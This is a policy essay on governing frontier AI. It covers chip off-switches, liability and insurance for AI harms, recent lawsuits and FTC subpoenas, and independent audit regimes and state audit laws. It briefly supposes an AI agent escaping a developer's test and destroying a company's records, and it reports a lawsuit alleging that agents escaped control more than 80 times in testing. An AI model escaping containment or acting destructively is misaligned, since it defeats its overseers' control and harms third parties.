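The hardest objection is about who would control the off-switch. Today it would probably be the United States, which cut off worldwide access to Fable in one evening on evidence it never published. A foreign hospital or bank that depended on American chips would have to trust Washington never to switch them off in the same way. Some designers propose that a chip's operating licence should need approval from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments, and that its security processor should use open designs that anyone can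 inspect. If all had to approve, any one government could switch the chips off by refusing, which a majority rule would prevent. Nobody has built such a system or worked out what happens if one of the governments does not respond. One of the most detailed proposals concedes that fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty.

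## Would the threat of damages make developers more careful?

Liability law lets developers decide how careful to be and makes them pay if they hurt someone, whereas limits on computing power require a government to decide in advance how much training is too much. Every country already has courts, so liability needs no new agency and often no new statute. But a court can only take what a company has, and the harms people fear most from frontier AI would cost far more than that.

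### What a victim has to prove

A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes will buy any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids. If c is the cost of the precaution, d the reduction in the chance of an accident and L the harm, the developer buys it when

c < d × L.

For example, a $3 million monitoring system that cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 4% saves $6 million in expected damages, so the developer buys it. A second system that costs $9 million and removes the remaining 4% would save only $4 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. Both decisions are right for society, and no official has to know which systems are on the market.

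This assumes that victims always win in court and collect in full. Whether they win depends on what they have to prove. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and destroys a shipping company's records.

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it was careless. The shipping company must show that the developer owed it a duty of care and caused the loss by taking less care than a reasonable developer would have. American judges often define carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge, which amounts to the inequality above. A developer that takes every worthwhile precaution therefore pays nothing, even if an accident happens. Carelessness can be hard to prove, because outsiders rarely know what precautions a developer took and may not know what a more careful one would have done. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as an accused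 embezzler, but he lost in a Georgia court in May 2025, partly because he had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. The shipping company's state might also bar negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff would only have to prove that the developer's activity caused the harm. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is the best-known advocate of using liability against catastrophic AI risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that developing frontier AI is also abnormally dangerous, because it can put many strangers at risk even if the developer is careful. His argument is plausible for frontier training, which only a few companies do, but courts have rarely added new activities to the category.

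Under product liability, a victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts also expect the victim to show that a safer design was feasible, which makes the claim resemble negligence. The shipping company would probably lose a product liability claim because the developer was still testing its agent and had not sold it.

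### When the harm exceeds a company's assets

Even a victim with a perfect case can't collect more than the defendant owns, and neither can a regulator imposing a fine. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this limit affects a company's behaviour.

Suppose a developer's next model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $2 billion precaution would halve that chance. To society the precaution is worth

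0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion,

so the developer ought to buy it. But if the developer has $100 billion in assets, the most it can lose is $100 billion, and under strict liability the precaution is worth only

0.005 × $100 billion = $0.5 billion.

It therefore declines. Under strict liability, only a developer with more than $400 billion to lose would buy the precaution.

Shavell found that negligence works somewhat better here, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability entirely. In the example, buying the precaution would remove the whole 1% chance of having to pay, saving the developer an expected $1 billion. This is still less than the precaution costs, but a developer with more than $200 billion would now buy it. However, victims of a careful developer get nothing, and the developer has no reason to ask whether it should train the model at all.

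Liability is even worse at encouraging precautions that make a disaster smaller instead of less likely. A shutdown system that limited the harm to $500 billion would also be worth $5 billion to society. It would be worth nothing to the developer, which loses its $100 billion either way. Economists have found that companies with limited assets sometimes take too much care, because victims can't take money that has already been spent on safety. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this cannot happen if the precaution only reduces the size of the harm. In the example, the effect is tiny anyway, about $10 million on a $2 billion precaution.

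A company's assets here include its market value, since its owners would lose that too. Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars, so the problem is less serious for it than for a start-up. But a catastrophe might destroy much of that value before victims could collect damages, and a company can protect its wealth by putting risky work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

### Punitive damages for near misses

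Courts could make developers pay in advance for some of the harm for which victims could not collect damages afterward. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, observes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes whose victims nobody could compensate. He proposes adding punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, when a system causes a smaller accident that could have become a catastrophe.

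In the example, the expected harm beyond the developer's assets is 1% of $900 billion, or $9 billion. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss that does $200 million of damage. To make the developer bear the missing $9 billion, a court would have to award

$9 billion ÷ 0.1 = $90 billion

in punitive damages after a near miss. If the $2 billion precaution halves the chance of both accidents, it now saves the developer about $5 billion, so the developer buys it.

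An American court would be unlikely to award that much. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional. At nine times the loss, the award would be $1.8 billion and the precaution would save the developer only about $0.6 billion. In 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in 2007 it held that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil accepts that current law greatly limits punitive damages and calls for changing it.

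Even with new law, the award would depend on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the court put it at 0.1% instead of 1%, the award would fall from $90 billion to $9 billion, and AI experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Weil conceded this in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He suggested that damages should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm and the uninsurable risk rise and fall together, which a court would also have trouble estimating.

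### Compulsory insurance

If the law required the developer to insure against the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so spending $2 billion on the precaution would save the developer $5 billion in premiums. But Shavell showed that this works only if insurers can see how careful their customers are. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, it charges the same premium either way. The developer is then less careful than an uninsured one, because it no longer has even its own $100 billion at stake. Economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found evidence of this effect in American car insurance, where more coverage led to more traffic deaths.

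Insurers can check equipment more easily than conduct. Shavell's example was a nuclear plant whose insurer could not tell how well the operators were trained. An AI insurer could confirm that a developer had installed a monitoring system, but it would need an auditor to learn whether anyone acted on the alerts.

The law could instead set a minimum level of assets for anyone training a frontier model. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that this may exclude companies that should be allowed to operate, since a small company might be able to pay for the average harm it causes but not for the worst case. Shavell's earlier paper also suggests making richer parties liable if they can control the company that causes the harm. A large investor that supplies a developer's computing power, as Amazon does for Anthropic, might qualify. Investors would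 then have a strong reason to inspect safety practices before providing more money or chips.

### The nuclear industry's pool

Nuclear power is the closest example of insurance against a rare disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operators of each large American nuclear site must buy $500 million of liability cover from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about the rest.

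The pool easily paid the roughly $71 million in claims and costs from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It could not have covered an accident like Fukushima, where compensation has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times the total coverage available in the United States. The Japanese government had to keep the operator solvent.

The pool's best feature is each company's financial stake in its competitors' safety. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute that inspects their plants, and its ratings affect what they pay for property insurance. If six AI developers each pledged $50 billion, they could pay victims up to $300 billion, and each would have reason to worry about the others' carelessness. But utilities mostly served separate regions and had few secrets worth stealing. OpenAI would be far less willing to admit inspectors who answered partly to Google, a direct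 competitor.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have been trying to reduce their exposure to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that W. R. Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. An executive at the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses at once from the same faulty AI agent.

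Some insurers do sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbot errors. These policies mainly help businesses that use AI, rather than its developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another source disputed that figure. Even $300 million is only 0.03% of the $1 trillion in the example.

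The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together held about $750 billion of capital in 2025, and they also need it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Requiring insurance against the full $1 trillion would therefore amount to a ban on training the model. A lower requirement seems more realistic. In a framework described by Harvard College (2026), Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities and use punitive damages for risks that no one can insure.

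### European law from December 2026

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers products that go on the market after that date, and it makes clear that software is a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. People can claim compensation for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or the loss of private data without showing that the developer was careless.

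The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the victim shows that this is likely. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a violation of the AI Act might help a victim win.

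The directive protects individuals, so the shipping company could not use it. Developers can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may limit this defence. Frontier developers will probably use this defence often, because their own researchers do not fully understand why their models behave as they do.

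In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume that a developer's breach of a duty of care caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Businesses harmed by AI, and people with purely financial losses, therefore have to rely on the different rules of the 27 EU countries.

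### Lawsuits in the United States

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

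The largest known payout in a lawsuit about AI was in a copyright case. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books. Copyright law sets minimum damages for each infringed work, so the authors didn't have to prove their losses, but victims of an AI accident have no similar minimum.

There is some evidence that lawsuits change what developers do. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued it in August 2025. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors that November. Regulators and legislators were also pressing both companies at the time, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Both changes also concerned harm to users that a family could see and describe to a jury, unlike a small chance of a disaster.

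Governments have since joined the private plaintiffs. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, British Columbia followed in September, and there are dozens of private suits (Newsroom America, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*). On 14 October eight more states sued, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Their strategy has worked against social media. Shortly before the eight states sued, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, three years after 42 attorneys general sued it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

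Arkansas also wants limits on OpenAI's advanced testing and its development of self-improving models until the company adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. If Arkansas won, a court order would impose these limits before a disaster, which damages cannot do. But a state judge would have to decide which safeguards were enough, with less technical help than the European Commission has.

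California's case comes closest to the risks of frontier AI. On 16 November, its attorney general sued OpenAI over the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control but failed to follow its own policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, one ruled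 against tugboat owners for lacking working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugboats carried them.

The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If the court instead counted each person who saw a misleading statement, a million readers could bring the total to billions of dollars. A large penalty is possible: in 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of its misleading communications about a medical implant. The nuisance claim is harder to predict. Paint companies paid $305 million in 2019 to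 settle a California nuisance case over lead paint, but two years later Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids.

Most American liability law is state law, and Congress could override much of it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Two bills from 2025, neither of which has become law, would change liability law. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by a Democratic and a Republican senator, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish enough information about those products.

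### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that break safety promises, under a federal law that bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it doesn't have to prove that the company intended to do so. In a current case, the agency and several states accuse the telehealth company Hims of sharing health information with Meta and others after assuring patients it would stay private, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026).

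The FTC would have an easy deception case against an AI company that falsely claimed to have passed an independent safety audit. It would be much harder to build one on the White House Accord's statement that companies "believe" they should have strong controls. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, many of whom choose a chatbot for its price or quality. And a company can avoid deception claims by promising less. That would not protect it from the FTC's power over unfair practices, which covers serious injuries that consumers cannot reasonably avoid.

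The FTC opened its investigation of AI companies in summer 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sent civil subpoenas to both companies in mid-October. The subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, and the agency reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests the agency is comparing what the companies promised with what they did. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested developers should be liable for harm when their cybersecurity tests lead to real hacks. By early December the FTC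 had announced no charges against either company.

ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that such investigations can lead to civil penalties. But for ordinary deception, the FTC can usually seek penalties only if a company violates an order the agency has already obtained against it. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It then violated the resulting order and paid $5 billion in 2019, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, yet its share price rose when the press reported the figure.

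### Harm that lawsuits don't reach

A victim first has to find out whose AI did the damage. *How to Count AIs* points out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a single agent may already combine several models. The article proposes that AIs act through a new kind of company, owned by people, that victims could sue. This would help victims identify whom to sue, but the limited-assets problem would return if the owners left very little money in the company.

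Once victims have identified the developer, it may blame the AI. Since January 2026, California law has barred developers and users of AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, but victims still have to prove causation. If a criminal used an AI model to plan an attack, the model's developer could argue that the criminal would have succeeded with another model, much as Anthropic argued that other models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. If victims of the trillion-dollar accident could prove their case only half the time, the precaution would be worth $250 million to the developer instead of $500 million.

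Courts are also slow. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which the Supreme Court reduced to about $500 million in 2008. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, $1 billion in damages due in ten years is equivalent to $386 million today. The executives who took the risk may also have left before the damages are due.

Governments are partly immune from lawsuits. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed a case by an American who said Ethiopia's government had infected his computer in Maryland with spyware. The law allows such claims only if the entire wrong takes place in the United States, and the spying had begun abroad. By the same reasoning, a foreign government could probably use an AI system to attack an American hospital without having to pay the victims. The US government is also immune from lawsuits over many of its own policy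 decisions, and its military contractors sometimes share that protection.

Collecting from a foreign company can be just as hard. A European who wins against OpenAI in a European court can try to seize what the company owns or earns in Europe, but a Chinese developer that only publishes weights may have nothing there to seize. The victim would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, and China has not joined the 2019 Hague convention on recognising foreign judgments. The United States has signed but not ratified it. The convention also lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages, so Weil's remedy would be especially hard to use across borders.

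### Innovation and open release

Critics say that liability discourages useful products as well as dangerous ones. It did so with vaccines in the 1980s, when so many American manufacturers left the market after lawsuits that Congress set up a separate compensation fund in 1986. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low or moderate liability costs went along with more research and development, while very high costs reduced it. This suggests that moderate liability encourages companies to invent safer products. It also counts against punitive awards of $90 billion, at least when the risk is uncertain.

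Supporters reply that without liability, regulators would have to choose the precautions, and regulators know less about the technology than developers do. Some legal scholars still see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the risks developers impose on others. He is right that liability can reward a precaution no regulator has thought of. But for catastrophic harms, the limited-assets problem means that someone has to require precautions directly or make insurers require them, and whoever sets the requirements needs to know which precautions work.

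Liability is hardest on developers that give their models away. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million from publishing a model's weights, other people would gain $1 billion, and criminals would use the model to do $80 million of harm. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would keep the weights private, and other people would lose the $1 billion. The EU's new directive partly avoids this problem by exempting open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, while a company that builds the software into a product remains liable for the product's defects. The exemption protects hobbyists and researchers, but if a criminal downloads an exempt model and uses it directly, the directive leaves the victims able to sue only the criminal.

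## When does an independent audit give real assurance?

Courts, insurers and regulators can reward a developer for being careful only if they can tell that it is, and most of the evidence is inside the company. In a third-party audit, someone the developer doesn't control examines that evidence. The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire auditors, but what those auditors can reveal depends on how much they are allowed to see.

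### What an auditor can examine

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how such audits could work. They want auditors to use non-public information to check developers' safety claims and compare the developers' practices with accepted standards. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI models and would gain from a bigger market for audits, but they are frank about how little current assessments can show.

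An auditor can test the model, for example to see whether it will write working attack code. The auditor can also check the developer's security and safeguards, including who can copy the weights, and use minutes and interviews to learn how the developer makes decisions, such as whether managers have overruled safety staff to meet a launch date. Finally, the auditor can check public claims, such as a statement that a model passed certain tests before release.

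A model evaluation covers only the first of these. Most outside testing of frontier models has been of this kind, and Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. Correct results can still give the wrong impression of the company. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while its engineers use a stronger internal model with fewer safeguards. The developer may connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the test. Or it may keep the weights on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them and then run the model without any filters.

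An audit of a company has to cover all its important models, its chips and its management. Records of chip use are particularly useful because they may reveal a large training run that the company did not disclose to the auditor.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer announces that it will release a new model only after a committee confirms that the model's safeguards block nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. A large customer wants to know whether this is true, and the developer agrees to an audit.

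The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope, which here is one model, one risk and one release decision. If the developer insists on leaving out the version its own staff use, the report should say so and give the reason. The audit also needs a measurable standard, so "nearly all" has to become a number, say 99% of the requests in a test set. The auditor should set this number before testing, because anyone who has seen the results may be tempted to choose a threshold that the model passes.

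The auditor gets access to the version of the model that customers will use and to another with the safeguards removed, which shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. The auditor also gets test logs, the committee's records and permission to interview staff. The developer promises not to read the auditor's questions or train on them. Very sensitive material can stay on the developer's premises, where the auditor reads it under a confidentiality agreement.

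The auditor then runs the test set, asks specialists to try to get past the safeguards, and repeats some of the developer's tests to see whether the results match. It also has to confirm that customers will get the same model it is testing.

An auditor might find that the safeguards block 99.5% of plain requests but only 80% when an expert splits the request into innocent-looking pieces. It might also find records showing that the committee approved the release two days before it received any results. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft and explain itself, and the auditor records the developer's objections. If the developer withholds documents without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

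The final report gives the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and recommended fixes. The board, and in some cases a regulator, receives the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The developer then improves its safeguards and the auditor tests them again.

Developers may make these fixes before the results come out. This makes them more willing to cooperate, but the public might then never learn that the committee had ignored its own rule. The findings can also go out of date within days if the developer changes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse if any of those conditions changes.

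### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

An audit at AAL-1 usually takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor tests several versions through the developer's online interface, reads a few internal documents and relies mostly on the company's own statements for the rest. A reader can conclude that a competent outsider found no glaring problem. The auditor might report finding no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, which is a much weaker claim than saying that it can't. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at this level.

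An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditor interviews staff in several departments, examines logs, repeats some of the developer's tests and confirms that customers are using the model it audited. A reader can conclude that the developer did what it claimed in the areas the auditor sampled. The audit would catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results. It might not catch fraud, because the auditor still assumes that the developer isn't trying to deceive it.

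An auditor that accepts documents without checking the facts can miss a very large problem. EY audited the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade. According to the Financial Times, EY relied for several years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee as proof of cash in a Singapore bank, without asking the bank itself. In 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist.

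At AAL-3, auditors stay for years, can examine anything, and continuously monitor major training runs and releases, so a reader could conclude that they would have found most attempts at concealment. AAL-4 is for a developer that may be using a government's resources to cheat. It would need logs that nobody can secretly alter, checks on the chips, and unannounced inspections by several teams. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement.

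In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A developer that reached AAL-2 would therefore still not have shown that it had no hidden model.

By very rough estimates, an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. If AAL-3 cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million but only about 0.01% for one earning $40 billion. Large developers have better reasons to object to the delay and the risk that auditors will leak their secrets than to the cost.

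### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

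About half the plants, chosen at random, entered a new system, while the others kept hiring their own auditors. In the new system, auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers remeasured some of the chimneys soon after the auditors did. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (a fifth of the typical variation between plants), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

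Because Duflo and colleagues chose the plants at random, the new system almost certainly caused the improvement. But they changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the repeat measurements. Auditing a factory is also easier than auditing an AI developer, since an engineer can compare a chimney's emissions with a legal limit.

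The collapse of the energy company Enron shows what can happen when an auditor depends on a client. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. When its partners discussed in February 2001 whether to keep such a risky client, they noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year. They kept Enron, which went bankrupt that December after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Congress then banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits.

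AI auditors would find it even harder to be independent, because they have so few possible clients. In other fields, professional rules treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be that many frontier developers. Evaluators also depend on developers for computing power. When METR investigated OpenAI over one of the 2026 break-ins, it used about $400,000 of free credits from the company, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

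The Gujarat system could be adapted. Developers would pay into a fund, a public body would assign each of them a qualified auditor, and a second team would repeat part of the audit. The assignment would hardly be random because there are only a handful of qualified auditors, but a developer could no longer drop an auditor for writing a critical report. Brundage and colleagues also want to move away from having clients pay their auditors, and called for progress by the end of 2026, before the industry grew used to that arrangement.

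### What the laws require

In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law to require audits of frontier developers. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). California's two new laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an independent audit (Cooley, 2026). Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models.

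| Law | Who must comply | Who approves the auditor | Who sees the report | What follows a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million, from 2028 | The developer hires an independent third party | The law has rules on reporting and publishing results | Penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 | No developer has to take part | The state designates qualified auditors | The law doesn't require publication | An auditor can lose its designation |
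| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check controls needed under state law, from 2029 | Auditors register, without the state's endorsement | The audited company | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit duty | – | – | – |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | The developer chooses a qualified evaluator | The European Commission's AI Office | Possible fines under the AI Act |

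An Illinois audit could be useful well outside the state, since a developer is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for one state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the law's text covers practically every major frontier developer worldwide, because people in Illinois can access their models.

The law's main weakness is the standard that auditors apply. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for a safety framework, which the developer writes itself. The framework must cover subjects such as catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the internal use of models, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises, but a developer that promises little can pass easily. If a developer weakens its framework, it must at least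 publish the change and a justification within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The penalty is also small. The maximum for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit would cost, so a developer would save little or nothing by complying. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these organizations take money from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That is weak protection, because a company could still replace a verifier whose result it disliked, as plants in Gujarat could replace their auditors the next year. The verifiers must report every year to the agency and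 the legislature on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at each company.

An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law dropped the commission, so the state will decide who is qualified to audit but not what a model has to pass. Developers still have some reason to take part, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that an audit took place, though this doesn't settle the case.

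AB 1405 has stricter rules on independence. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that auditors may not assess systems they helped to build, or work they were responsible for as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months. Each report must also describe any gaps in the evidence the auditor was given. But the legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they have audited. An earlier draft banned this for 12 months after the audit, while the final law only bans seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could apply for one as soon as the audit ends.

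The EU's Code allows developers to skip the outside evaluation if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. But it has the advantage that outside evaluators' reports generally go to the AI Office. The Commission can also appoint its own experts, so a developer that chose a lenient evaluator would risk a second evaluation.

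### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed closer scrutiny, with outside evaluators embedded in the companies that build frontier AI. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Unlike visiting auditors, embedded evaluators are on site every day, so they could notice a dangerous experiment with an unreleased model while someone can still stop it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept its own inspectors at nuclear plants for the same reason.

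But those inspectors work for the government, and the plant can't remove them. A company that invites evaluators can limit what they see or end the arrangement. The evaluators may also come to think like their hosts. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, why it had missed so many problems before the financial crisis. He found that its examiners, some of whom worked inside the banks, were often too deferential to the banks. Embedded evaluators would be more credible if someone other than the company paid them, if they moved between companies every few years, and if they could report a danger to a regulator without asking permission.

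### Private bodies with public powers

Governments could also let private organisations set the standards. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government commission license several such organisations, and that each developer be free to choose whether to join one. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its model. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if it broke the rules and its organisation withdrew its certificate.

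This would let a private auditor withdraw something valuable. If a developer expected to pay $300 million in damages for misuse over the next few years, losing its certificate would cost it far more than the largest fine in Illinois. Ball also argues that competition between the organisations would encourage them to find better ways of regulating.

But the licensed organisations would also compete for members, and a developer might prefer the most lenient. Something similar happened before the 2008 crisis, when banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate mortgage securities. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry. The government commission would have to watch the licensed organisations closely, which requires much of the expertise that Ball's plan is meant to find outside government. Victims of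 a misused model could often sue only the criminal who misused it. Brundage and colleagues, who include Ball, warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

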